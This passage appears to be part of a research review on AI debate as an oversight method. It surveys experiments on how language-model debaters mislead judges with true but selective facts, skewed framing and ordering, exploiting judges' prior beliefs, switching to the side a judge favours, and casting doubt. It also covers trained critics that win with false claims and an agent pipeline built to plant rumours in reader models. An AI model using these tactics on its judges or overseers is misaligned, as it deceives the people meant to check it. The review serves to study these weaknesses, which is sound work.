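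Most of the tactics that would survive style normalization are falsehoods or irrelevant objections. The judge could see the whole problem and solution, so Bob couldn't win by hiding a fact like the rise in stroke deaths. The experiments are therefore better evidence about which step a debater chooses to dispute than about strategic omission.

They also can't show that the word limit caused any of these tactics. Nobody counted how often critics bluffed or quibbled with and without a limit, and the critics could still use bold type and capitals when extra length stopped helping. A direct test would be to paraphrase every critique before the judge reads it and continue training on the resulting verdicts. Bob would then gain nothing from capitals, and could put more effort into finding real gaps or inventing them. The standard Gemini judge usually rejected his quibbles, while the weakened one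 believed many of his bluffs, so paraphrasing could improve debates under the standard judge and still leave the weakened one open to deception.

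## Experiments on misleading with true facts

The trained critics in the mathematics debates won mostly with false claims and irrelevant objections. Other experiments, the earliest of which studied people, restrict speakers to true statements and measure how much they can still mislead.

### People who mislead without lying

Suppose a car has needed a mechanic twice in the past year because it wouldn't start. When a buyer asks whether it has ever had problems, the owner replies that it drives smoothly and started last week in freezing weather. Both statements are true, but the buyer will probably conclude that the car is reliable.

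Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, call this paltering, which means actively using true statements to create a false impression. They distinguish it from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and from lying by omission, which is passively failing to disclose relevant information. Alice's sentence about heart deaths is a palter because, although it depends on a strategic omission, it also gives the judge a positive reason to think the drug saves lives.

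Paltering seems to be common. Of 184 executives on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School, 52% said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, while only 21% said they told outright lies that often. In another experiment, 550 people imagined selling the car and could earn a $1 bonus for a sale. Telling the truth gave them a 30% chance of selling it. One group could instead tell a lie that raised the chance to 80%, and 55% did so. The other group could palter, which raised the chance to only 60%, and 71% did so. People rated the palter as more ethical than the lie, and this difference in ratings statistically accounted for the difference in how often they chose each.

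Rogers and colleagues also tested how well paltering works. They had 80 students play the owner of land worth much more for commercial use than for housing. Each student negotiated with a trained buyer who planned to use the land commercially, and asked the buyer directly about those plans. Some buyers told the truth, some lied, and others paltered by saying that they had only ever built housing.

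| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price accepted | Buyer's honesty, rated from 1 to 7 after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The palter worked about as well as the lie, and none of the differences between them in the table was statistically significant. Asking a direct question didn't protect the sellers, because they accepted a true answer to a different question. A judge in a consultancy can make the same mistake.

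Paltering also had drawbacks, though. In an online version with 98 pairs, 15% of pairs failed to reach a deal when the buyer was told to palter, compared with 2% when the buyer was told to be honest. Paltering buyers who reached a deal made 16% more profit, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers counted the failed deals. Buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers, after learning the truth, rated it at 2.8. In the face-to-face experiment, learning the truth also made sellers less willing to negotiate with the same buyer again.

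A debater would usually escape this last cost. A frozen judge doesn't remember Alice's earlier debates, so she can't lose its trust over time.

### Six facts summarized twice

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested whether language models mislead with true facts when they have a goal but no instruction to deceive. Its 160 scenarios cover eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law. In each one, somebody has to make a decision, and the model receives three facts for one option and three against it.

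The model summarizes these facts twice. One prompt asks for a summary to support the decision. The other gives the model a role in an institution and a goal, such as increasing the number of families who enroll in an insurance plan. Both prompts list the same facts in the same order. The researchers tested 12 configurations of models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, including some models both with and without a reasoning mode.

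They compared the two summaries on five measures. A positive change means that the goal moved the summary in the institution's favor or, for specificity, that the summary lost more numbers.

| Measure | What it captures | Average change | Range across configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Share of favorable facts included, minus share of adverse facts included | 0.006 | −0.004 to 0.031 |
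| Emphasis | Text about favorable facts minus text about adverse facts, divided by the total | 0.056 | −0.028 to 0.146 |
| Ordering | How often a favorable fact comes before an adverse one | 0.106 | 0.035 to 0.171 |
| Specificity | Share of the numbers in the facts that the summary leaves out | 0.016 | −0.005 to 0.039 |
| Framing | Wording of each fact, scored 1 if it favors the goal, 0 if neutral and −1 if it works against the goal | 0.202 | 0.146 to 0.305 |

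As an example of selection, a neutral summary that includes all six facts scores 3/3 − 3/3 = 0. If the summary written with a goal leaves out one adverse fact, it scores 3/3 − 2/3 = 0.33, so the change is 0.33. The largest average change, 0.031, came from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and is equivalent to dropping one extra adverse fact in 15 of the 160 scenarios.

Even with a goal, the models included 98.9% of the favorable facts and 98.5% of the adverse ones, so the selection score was near zero because they omitted few facts of either kind. The score alone doesn't show this, because leaving out one favorable and one adverse fact also gives 0.

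Ordering and framing changed the most. Three favorable and three adverse facts make nine favorable-adverse pairs, so the average change in ordering is equivalent to reversing about one pair in each summary. The change in framing is equivalent to changing about one in five descriptions from neutral wording to wording that favors the goal. Framing changed significantly in all 12 configurations, ordering in 11 and emphasis in 7. Neither larger models nor reasoning modes were consistently more neutral.

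For example, the facts for one insurance summary included that a family could pay up to $8,900 a year out of pocket and that the plan covers out-of-network care only in listed emergencies. When given the goal, the model wrote that the maximum was "just $8,900" and described the limit on out-of-network care as an "emergency safety net". It also claimed that this limit keeps premiums low, which was not among the facts.

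Part of the measured change arose because only the neutral prompt told the model to use nothing but the supplied facts. When Giannouris and colleagues removed that instruction for two models, the change in ordering shrank by 23% and 36% but remained significant, and the change in framing stayed about the same. The framing scores are approximate. A small AI model assigned them, and it agreed with a human check in 79 of 100 cases.

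To test whether these changes mislead readers, two annotators who could see all six facts compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which prompt had produced each summary. The pairs were the 25 with the highest overall distortion scores and the 25 with the lowest. In 56% of judgments on the high-scoring pairs, the annotators picked the summary written with a goal as the one that gave a more favorable impression than the facts justified, compared with 14% on the low-scoring pairs. The comparison can't show which of the five changes was responsible, and invented claims like the one about premiums may also have contributed.

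### What a neutral rewrite would change

A rewriter could undo much of the framing by deleting "just" and replacing "emergency safety net" with a plain statement of what the plan covers. But it would probably keep the invented claim about premiums.

Paraphrasing each sentence would leave the facts in the same order. A program could shuffle them to remove any advantage from putting favorable facts first. Shuffling is easy with a list of separate facts, but it would ruin an argument in which each step depends on the one before. Even with a limit on total length, a debater could emphasize favorable facts by using most of its words on them. To prevent this, the rewriter would have to give each fact about the same amount of space.

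So a rewriter that also shuffled the facts could remove much of what these models did to favor the goal. Giannouris and colleagues tried a simpler remedy on two small models. They told the models to cover every fact without softening or amplifying any, which cut the change in framing by almost two thirds. The instruction may not work as well on models trained to win, since Kenton and colleagues' critic ended up behaving the same way under two different prompts.

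### Why trained debaters might omit more

The low rate of omission is encouraging, but the models were only given a goal in the prompt and weren't rewarded for persuading anyone. They may have relied on framing because models asked to promote something easily produce it. The redirection hypothesis predicts that a debater in training would omit more facts once a rewriter removed the framing. The experiment can't test this because the models never learned from a reader's response.

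The task also made it easy to include every fact. The models summarized a numbered list of six short facts, and the prompt asked them to be concise but set no strict word limit, whereas debaters in the hidden-passage experiments had to choose a few quotations from a whole story. A debater with room for only two of the six facts that picked two favorable ones would have a selection score of 2/3 − 0 = 0.67, more than 20 times the largest average change in the experiment.

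In a debate, however, each side is supposed to present its own case, so such a score isn't a sign of deception. The relevant measure is the selection score of the whole transcript, which is 0 if Alice presents two favorable facts and Bob presents two adverse ones. If Bob finds only one, the score is 0.33, and the judge has a one-sided picture of the evidence.

Models may also be able to withhold information strategically without doing so by default. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested eight models in a classic economic game in which an adviser knows a number and wants a listener to act as if it were somewhat higher. In the standard solution, the adviser reveals only which of several ranges the number falls in, because the listener wouldn't believe anything more precise.

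Without guidance, the models announced the number plus their own bias, which hides nothing from a listener who knows the bias and can subtract it. When the experimenter told the models how many ranges the solution has, those with stronger reasoning worked out the exact ranges and used them. The strongest did this in 84% to 99% of its messages, while models without reasoning never did. But being vague left the models worse off in 29 of 32 test conditions, so the experiment can't show what they would do if vagueness helped them. Debate training would reward vagueness whenever vague arguments won more verdicts.

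Training can also cause omissions without any reward for persuasion. *IatroBench* (2026) scores models' medical advice on what they fail to tell patients. It argues that a model learns to refuse if safety training heavily penalizes dangerous statements but hardly penalizes dangerous silence. A debater trained this way might omit a drug's side effects out of caution rather than strategy. Anyone counting a debater's omissions would therefore need to compare them with those in the same model's neutral answers, as Giannouris and colleagues did.

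### True posts that suggest an unsupported conclusion

Selecting and ordering true facts can mislead much more effectively when a system is designed to do it. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) built a system that promotes a rumor without stating it as fact. One AI role gathers true material related to the rumor, another arranges it into a series of social media posts, and a third checks the posts against the sources and requests revisions. Other models then read the posts and decide whether they support the rumor.

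One rumor concerned the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. The posts reported that a police officer was at the scene when the attack began, and later that he had died. The reading model concluded from these posts that he was the first victim, although no post gave the order of the deaths.

Across 1,090 rumors from six news events, twelve of the fourteen reading models accepted the rumor more than 65% of the time. For rumors about *Charlie Hebdo*, the acceptance rate was 77.0% with the full system and 26.8% with a single model working from one prompt. Leaving out either the revisions or the step that put the posts in order also lowered the rate.

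Using more readers didn't solve the problem. When five copies of a model voted, the majority still accepted between 60% and 75% of the rumors, depending on the model family. Another model that read the posts and all five reports accepted between 58% and 70%. These readers had all seen the same selected evidence, so their agreement added no new information.

An opponent can't win by disputing the posts, since they are true. Removing the most influential one may not help much either. In a separate test on sets of posts that had already misled one model, Hu and colleagues found that the false impression usually came from several posts together. They removed the post that had most increased belief in the rumor when a model read it alone, and this reversed the verdict in only 15.5% of the sets, compared with 4.8% when they removed another post at random.

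Bob could instead attack the inference by pointing out that no post says who died first. Hu and colleagues tested something similar with a program that checks whether any single post directly establishes the claim. Giving the reading models the result raised their accuracy by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. But a dishonest opponent could also object that no single post proves a claim. This would cast doubt on many better-founded claims, because the program found direct support in only 39% of the sets promoting claims that were not rumors.

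This is strong evidence that arranging true material can mislead language models, but none of the readers heard from an opponent who could see the rest of the evidence. The system also wrote its own posts, so wording may account for part of its success. A rewriter would probably keep the suggested connection between the officer's presence and his death, because neither sentence needs emotive language to suggest it.

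### Recognizing an omission from the text alone

Giannouris and colleagues could measure omission by counting, because they had supplied all the relevant facts. Outside such experiments, someone has to decide which missing facts matter. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, did this for 2,216 public claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated between 2019 and 2025.

Yi treats a message as misleading if the conclusion it encourages differs from the one the evidence supports. One example is a social media post with accurate figures showing that poverty fell under President Trump and rose under President Biden. It encourages readers to credit or blame the presidents' policies, but leaves out the pandemic and temporary relief programs that affected the figures.

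For each message, an AI model extracted evidence from the fact-checkers' article and proposed a main cause of misleadingness. People then checked the proposal against the evidence, and an adjudicator settled difficult cases. The table shows the results for the 2,052 messages that received a main cause.

| Main cause | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Conclusion that the evidence doesn't support | 24.8% |
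| Exaggeration or distorted numbers | 22.8% |
| Omission or selective presentation | 17.6% |
| Fabricated or altered content | 16.1% |
| Real content in the wrong context | 11.2% |
| Wrong attribution | 7.5% |

Omission was therefore slightly more common than fabrication in this collection. However, fact-checkers choose claims that already look doubtful, so the shares don't describe public debate in general. The categories also overlap, but each message received only one main label. The post about poverty, for example, omits context to suggest an unsupported conclusion.

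It is hard to tell how reliably people could apply these labels. Reviewers checked about a third of the messages a second time, but Yi reports no measure of how often they agreed. The reviewers also started from the AI model's suggestions, which may have influenced them.

Yi then asked five AI models to identify the main cause from the claim and a short description of its context, without the fact-checkers' evidence. Yi scored the models using F1, which combines how many of the omissions a model finds with how often it is right when it reports one. A perfect score is 1.

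| Model | F1 score for omission |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.28 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.09 |

The same models were much better at describing the impression a message gives, and between 84% and 97% of their descriptions fully matched the reference. But they often didn't identify a missing fact as the cause of that impression. Some of these errors may reflect overlap between categories rather than a failure to notice the omission.

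A judge in a consultancy would face the same difficulty with Alice's sentence about heart deaths.

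## Experiments on judges' prior beliefs and on concessions

When an argument leaves out a fact, the judge may fill the gap with what they already believe. If the judge in the drug debate already thinks heart drugs generally save lives, Alice only has to confirm that belief with her sentence about heart deaths, while Bob has to overturn it.

Suppose the judge starts out 70% confident that the drug saves lives. To bring that below 50%, Bob needs evidence that is more than about 2.3 times (70/30) as likely if the drug doesn't save lives as if it does. If the judge starts at 90%, Bob needs evidence that is more than nine times as likely. It is reasonable for the judge to rely on prior beliefs, because they are often right. But a debater who knows those beliefs can pick true claims that fit them, and rewriting the argument in a neutral style would leave those claims in place.

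### Mainstream and skeptical judges

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested debate on people with opinions about COVID-19. From 650 candidates, the researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 skeptics. The judges assessed claims on topics such as how well cloth masks work compared with surgical ones. Experts had checked these claims against scientific articles.

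In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued that a claim was true or false for three rounds, and the judge could question either one. In each consultancy, the judge questioned a single copy. All the copies could cite reference sources. The table shows how often judges were right before and after 448 sessions of each kind.

| Format and judges | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% |
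| Debate, skeptical | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Consultancy, mainstream | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Consultancy, skeptical | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Mainstream and skeptical judges both became about 7 points more accurate during the debates. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and skeptical judges more accurate, which is why debate's advantage over consultancy in final accuracy was larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for skeptics (4.7 points, not statistically significant). The researchers cite this larger advantage when they emphasize that debate helped mainstream judges most.

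Both groups also started with almost the same accuracy, so their general views about COVID-19 seem to have had little effect on how they judged these particular claims. This makes the experiment a weaker test of strong prior beliefs than it first appears.

A judge's own first answer is better evidence of what they believed about a claim. The next table, calculated from the published results, shows how often a judge ended up with the consultant's answer.

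| Consultant's answer | Judge already agreed | Judge first disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 81% | 51% |
| Right | 90% | 75% |

A wrong consultant gained 30 points from arguing for what the judge already believed, while a right one gained 15. Part of this gap may arise because the claims that judges got wrong at first were probably harder to judge. Even so, it suggests that a sympathetic judge helps a speaker with a weak case more than a speaker with a strong one. The judges' beliefs were not very firm, though. Judges who started with the right answer gave it up about half the time when a wrong consultant argued against it.

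### What the opponent corrected

An opponent could help by protecting a right answer or by correcting a wrong one. The researchers grouped judges by their initial confidence on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Initial confidence | Right answers abandoned, consultancy | Right answers abandoned, debate | Wrong answers corrected, consultancy | Wrong answers corrected, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–40 | 40.7% | 11.8% | 53.6% | 61.5% |
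| 40–70 | 35.6% | 20.2% | 46.5% | 50.0% |
| 70–100 | 26.7% | 13.1% | 41.9% | 33.3% |

Judges who started with the right answer were more likely to keep it after a debate than after consultancy, and the difference was statistically significant at all three levels of confidence. Debate was no better than consultancy at correcting wrong answers, with no significant difference at any level. Two thirds of the judges who started out confident in a wrong answer were still wrong after a full debate.

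One reason may be that in a debate, someone always defends the answer the judge already believes. A judge who believes a false claim can treat Alice's arguments for it as confirmation. When a consultant argues for the right answer, nobody defends the false claim.

Most of the persuasion in these sessions came from content. Two language models searched the transcripts for persuasion strategies. Both detected conflicting evidence in 67% of debates, but they rarely found stories, appeals to empathy or attempts to build rapport. Style normalization would therefore have removed little of what the judges were responding to, although these debaters weren't trained to win.

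### Debaters who know what the judge believes

The human judges argued with debaters who knew nothing about them. To test tailored arguments, the researchers used GPT-4o as the judge and gave it personas that matched the human participants' demographics and beliefs. The debaters could read the persona and adapt to it in one version but not in another.

With debate, these judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew their persona and 77.3% when they didn't, so tailoring arguments to it did no visible harm when both sides could do it. This result is encouraging, and it is the most direct evidence here on whether an opponent protects a judge from arguments that exploit the judge's beliefs.

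However, the personas were poor substitutes for people. After debates, a judge with a persona gave the same answer as the matching person 66.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% for a judge without a persona. The personas also raised accuracy by about 8 points over GPT-4o without one, even though half of them held skeptical views. They may have made the model judge more carefully without giving it beliefs that a debater could exploit. Both debaters also worked from instructions alone, whereas a debater in training would have many attempts to discover which claims a particular kind of judge accepts too easily.

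The researchers also tried climate claims, but only with model judges, so the results from people cover just one subject.

### Judges who start with a false belief

Carro and colleagues (2026) chose subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and images of black holes. Each participant first said which of two general statements was true, for example that people have or haven't built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific statements that followed from these. One was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The other was that it paid for research into such flights and gave up when they proved unworkable.

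Next, the participant read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and answered again. Other participants questioned a single consultant.

| Format | Judge's general belief | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate | False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Consultancy | True | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
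| Consultancy | False | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |

Across both kinds of judge, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement, while accuracy in consultancy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate moved 21% of all judges from a wrong answer to a right one and only 4% from right to wrong. Consultancy moved about as many judges in each direction, yet it raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

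Judges with a false general belief improved most, but their final accuracy was still slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. So the debate seems to have weakened the false belief in many judges without convincing them of the truth. The comparison with consultancy is also less secure than the headline result. The debate group started nearly 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. With so few judges, chance could easily account for the 9-point gap in final accuracy.

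To test whether the correction carried over to related questions, the team also had another 89 participants read a debate and then answer a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing.

This experiment measures how much a judge's false belief persists through debate, but not how well a debater could exploit it. The debaters didn't know what the judge believed. The dishonest debater also had to argue from the false general statement throughout, so it had to deny that supersonic aircraft existed instead of choosing true facts that made the ban seem unlikely. An honest opponent can contradict that denial directly by naming Concorde, a supersonic airliner.

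### Model judges with assigned beliefs

Language models judging the same debates did not reliably benefit. Without an assigned belief, most of the larger models already gave the right answers, so they had little room to improve. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. Debate most clearly harmed Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, whose accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

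Carro and colleagues then told the models to hold either the true or the false general belief. Among judges with the false belief, the effect of debate depended on the model.

| Judge told the false belief | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |

For Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy had the opposite effect on judges with the false belief, raising their accuracy from 11% to 21%. This again fits the idea that a debate gives judges an advocate for whatever they already think. But consultancy also lowered the accuracy of judges with the true belief from 92% to 75%, whereas debate raised it slightly, to 93.4%.

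However, an assigned belief differs from a real one. These judges were instructed to respond authentically from their assigned perspective, but were also allowed to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model might see a conflict between these instructions. A judge that stuck to the false belief may have been playing its part. The result is still a warning for automated training, where developers might unknowingly write judge instructions that favor one answer.

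Adding judges helps only if they don't all lean the same way. When the team sorted human participants into groups of three and counted their votes, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3%. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did worse when they discussed the debate together. A judge who was alone in holding the right belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while a judge who was alone in holding the false belief adopted the right answer 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven judges that mixed different models and personas, minority judges gave up the right answer 11.1% of the time and adopted it 27.8% of the time, so discussion favored the right answer.

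### Choosing the side the judge prefers

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) let the debaters choose their sides, which were assigned in the experiments described so far. They used questions without an agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas such as whether a teacher should ignore a struggling student who is cheating in an exam.

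The team first asked four models what they would do in 300 such cases. They asked each model each question five times, treated its most common answer as its belief, and then reworded the question. They kept the 145 cases in which every model gave a consistent answer. This shows that the answers were stable, but not that the models believed them the way a person would.

Before a debate, each model picked the side it wanted to defend. When the instructions described a judge whose character conflicted with the model's own answer, the models often switched to the side that would suit the judge. For example, a model that put duty above revenge might face a judge described as vindictive. Without a description of the judge, they rarely switched, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance.

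Facing an opponent didn't consistently discourage models from switching positions. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, but GPT-4o and o3 switched more often in debates. The team calls this behavior sycophantic, though it is also a sensible response to instructions to win over that judge.

The danger is greatest when a proposer chooses its own answer, as in the mathematics debates of Kenton and colleagues. If the judge rules according to a false belief, a proposer can win by giving the answer the judge expects, and could support it with only true facts. Training would then make the proposer less accurate as well as mislead the judge. The critic can prevent this only if its evidence is strong enough to overcome the belief, and the COVID-19 results suggest that evidence often fails to do so when the judge is confident.

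The actual judge in these debates, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no assigned character and was told to be objective. So the experiment shows that models cater to a judge, but it can't show whether doing so helps them win.

### Persuasive sides and better arguments

The judge seems to have had prior leanings on the cases. Each case was debated many times, with different models arguing each side. In the format where both debaters wrote at the same time, the judge picked the same side of a case in 84.5% of its debates, on average. If the debaters' skill had decided most verdicts, the winning side would have changed more often.

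Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. Another possibility is that one side usually had the better case. For example, one question was whether a personal trainer should claim more certifications than they have, and most judges would say no however well someone argued for it.

The same doubt applies to the main finding of the 2025 experiment, that all four models were more persuasive when defending the side they believed in. The team takes this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but they didn't measure what the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, believed. If it shared the debaters' opinions, as similar language models often might, then a debater arguing for its own belief was usually arguing for the judge's belief too. The advantage could come from agreement with the judge instead of sincerity.

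A comparison of individual arguments makes this explanation more plausible. The team gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments that the same model had written on the same question, one for its own view and one against it. GPT-5-chat more often chose the argument against the model's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. If sincere arguments were better written or better supported, GPT-5-chat should have chosen them more often.

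Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against a belief may take more effort and produce more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people. A debater with the harder side may also need more evidence to have any chance. Either way, an instruction to reward the clearest and best-supported argument wouldn't necessarily favor the side the debater considers right.

### The advantage of speaking second

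The 2025 experiment also compared simultaneous debates with sequential ones, in which the second debater reads the first debater's speech before replying. Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates and took turns opening. If the order had made no difference, the second speaker would have won about 145 of them, and seldom more than 162. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won significantly more often than expected by chance.

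The second debater gets an extra chance to attack in each round and also has the last word. A true but misleading claim is especially useful in the last speech, because nobody can supply the missing context afterwards. The critics that learned to agree first and reverse in their final turn also exploited the lack of a reply.

Changing the format could remove this advantage, though style normalization wouldn't. When both debaters write at the same time, the experimenters can show the judge each debate in both orders and average the verdicts. They can't swap the speeches in a sequential debate, because the second speech responds to the first. The drawback of simultaneous speeches is that a debater can't answer a misleading claim until the next round, and can't answer one made in the last round at all.

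### Trust in the system being judged

A judge also has beliefs about the speakers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied people checking the answers of an AI system they knew was usually, but not always, right.

Recchia and colleagues first reanalyzed conversations from a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with an AI assistant outperformed both unassisted people and the AI alone. On a factual quiz, people who answered correctly had exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the assistant, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the assistant's. This strategy can produce good scores without anyone evaluating an argument.

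The paper reports a small experiment in which 192 people answered difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who could chat with it were right 69% of the time. A group that also saw one argument for each answer was right 73% of the time, so even with a short debate, people did no better than if they had accepted the model's answers.

For the main experiment, they recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The participants saw an answer from GPT-4 with an explanation and could research it online. Half also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. The suggestions gave no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong.

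This experiment had no opposing debater, so it doesn't show that debate would fail in the same way. It does expose a gap in the usual comparison between debate and consultancy. A consultant is right half the time by design, so a judge who always trusts it scores 50%, which is a low baseline for debate to beat. A deployed system might be right 90% of the time, and a judge who always trusted it would score 90% without catching any mistakes.

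If the judge knows which debater is presenting the deployed system's own answer, Bob, the critic, starts at a disadvantage. By the calculation at the start of this section, he needs evidence more than nine times as likely if Alice is wrong as if she is right. Alice's past accuracy justifies the judge's caution, but that caution also helps her on the few occasions when she is wrong. As training makes her more accurate, Bob's task becomes harder. Hiding which answer came from the deployed system would reduce the problem, and a neutral rewrite would help by removing clues about who wrote what.

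### Why admitting a weakness can help

A debater can also try to earn trust within a single debate, as Alice does when she tries to look candid by admitting that stroke deaths rose.

Suppose that half of all debaters are honest, and that honest debaters admit a weak point 60% of the time and dishonest ones 20%. After an admission, the chance that the speaker is honest is 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 75%. The admission is informative as long as dishonest debaters seldom make one. But if training teaches them to admit weak points just as often as honest debaters, the true chance falls back to 50%. A trained judge could learn this, but a frozen judge would keep estimating 75%.

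Admitting a weakness also hurts Alice's case less in a debate than in a consultancy, because Bob would probably have raised it anyway. If she raises it first, she can say that stroke deaths rose without giving the figures that would let the judge compare the rise with the fall in heart deaths.

In persuasion research, a two-sided message is one that includes the other side's points. It is refutational if it answers those points and nonrefutational if it only mentions them. In *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages*, a 1999 meta-analysis, Daniel O'Keefe found that refutational messages were on average more persuasive than one-sided ones, while nonrefutational messages were slightly less persuasive. Both effects were small, with correlations below 0.1 in size. A correlation of 0.1 is roughly the difference between persuading 55% of readers and persuading 45%.

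In the drug debate, this pattern would favor the truth. Bob can admit that heart deaths fell and answer with the larger rise in stroke deaths. Alice can mention the stroke deaths, but she has no true answer to them.

But the research on two-sided messages mostly studies people who read a single message with no opponent to reply. Small average effects are also weak evidence of what a debater could achieve after thousands of attempts on one judge.

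### Concessions in AI debates

There is very little direct evidence about concessions by AI debaters. In both of their studies, Carro and colleagues told the debaters not to concede or abandon their position, so neither study can show what happens when a debater does. When Kenton and colleagues' critic conceded early, it admitted that the proposer's whole solution was correct and earned nothing for doing so. The critics that agreed first and reversed later come closest to using a concession as a tactic, but they gained from the order of the turns, and the experiment doesn't show that agreeing made them more believable.

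No published experiment appears to have measured whether debaters win more often when they admit a true weakness in their own case, or whether training makes them admit such weaknesses more often. A simple experiment would vary only whether Alice mentions the stroke deaths before Bob does, keeping her other facts and the length of her speech the same. Running it both when she is right and when she is wrong would show in which case the admission helps her more.

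Style normalization would leave such an admission in place, but a strict word limit would discourage it. If Alice has 50 words, a ten-word admission uses a fifth of her speech, so she would probably make one only if the trust it earned would help her more than another fact about heart deaths.

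## Doubt as a winning strategy when debates end without an answer

If the judge sides with one debater by default when the question is still open at the end, that debater doesn't have to prove anything, only stop its opponent from settling the question. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) reports Gaskins's 1992 complaint that people increasingly defend their views in public by saying, "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong".

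Suppose the drug is already in use, and the judge will withdraw it only if more than 80% confident that it raises total deaths. The judge starts at 50%. Bob presents a trial whose results are five times as likely if the drug raises deaths as if it doesn't, which raises the judge's confidence to 83% (odds of 5 to 1). Alice truthfully replies that deaths didn't rise at one hospital. The judge thinks such a finding is 0.7 times as likely if the drug raises deaths as if it doesn't. The judge's confidence falls to 78% (odds of 3.5 to 1), so the drug stays in use.

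Alice hasn't shown that the drug saves lives, and the judge still thinks it probably doesn't. Alice would have needed five independent findings like this one to make the judge even 50% confident that it does.

The finding also deserves much less weight than the judge gave it. Suppose there are 20 hospitals, and each has a 35% chance of showing no rise in deaths if the drug raises deaths and a 50% chance if it doesn't. The factor of 0.7 (35/50) would be right for a hospital picked at random. But Alice searched all 20 for one that showed no rise, and she was almost certain to find one even if the drug raises deaths. Her finding is therefore almost no evidence about the drug, and the judge's confidence should stay at 83%. Style normalization would not correct this error, because it would leave her sentence unchanged.

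### Where the default comes from

The judge's prior belief can determine which side wins by default. A judge who starts at 50% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 4 to pass 80%, while one who starts at 20% needs a ratio above 16.

A burden-of-proof rule states who loses if nobody proves their case. Kenton and colleagues included one in their judge's instructions. If Alice relied on an advanced theorem without proving it, the judge had to count her solution as incorrect. They also warned the judge that she might cite theorems that don't exist. But the judge had to decide which theorems were advanced, so Bob could in principle defeat a correct answer by disputing a citation.

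A debater can change the default during the debate by reframing the question. A judge who is 78% confident that a drug raises deaths would answer "probably" to "Does the drug raise deaths?" but "no" to "Is it proved that the drug raises deaths?" if the standard of proof is 80%. Alice gains if she gets the judge to consider whether Bob has proved his claim instead of whether it is right. The critics in the July 2026 mathematics experiment used a similar tactic when they called solutions incomplete as proofs, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones.

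Kenton and colleagues told their judge to rule on Alice's final answer and not on her reasoning. This limits the tactic of casting doubt but makes judging harder. Even if Bob exposes a flaw in her reasoning, her answer may still be right, and the judge may have to solve the problem to find out.

### Which side should have to prove its case

*The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) models an arbitrator who decides how much compensation a defendant owes a plaintiff. The arbitrator can verify the evidence each side submits, but not how much each side knows, so unraveling fails. Shin derives a simple decision rule for the arbitrator and shows how it should change with the quality of each side's information.

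A small example shows why the default should depend on who is better informed. Suppose that one more document exists and is equally likely to favor Alice or Bob. Alice has a 60% chance of having it and Bob has a 90% chance, and either would present it if it helped. If neither does, there are two explanations:

- The document favors Alice and she doesn't have it, which has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20.
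- The document favors Bob and he doesn't have it, which has probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

The missing document therefore has an 80% chance of favoring Alice. If the other evidence is balanced, the judge should rule for her by default and require Bob, who is better informed, to prove his case.

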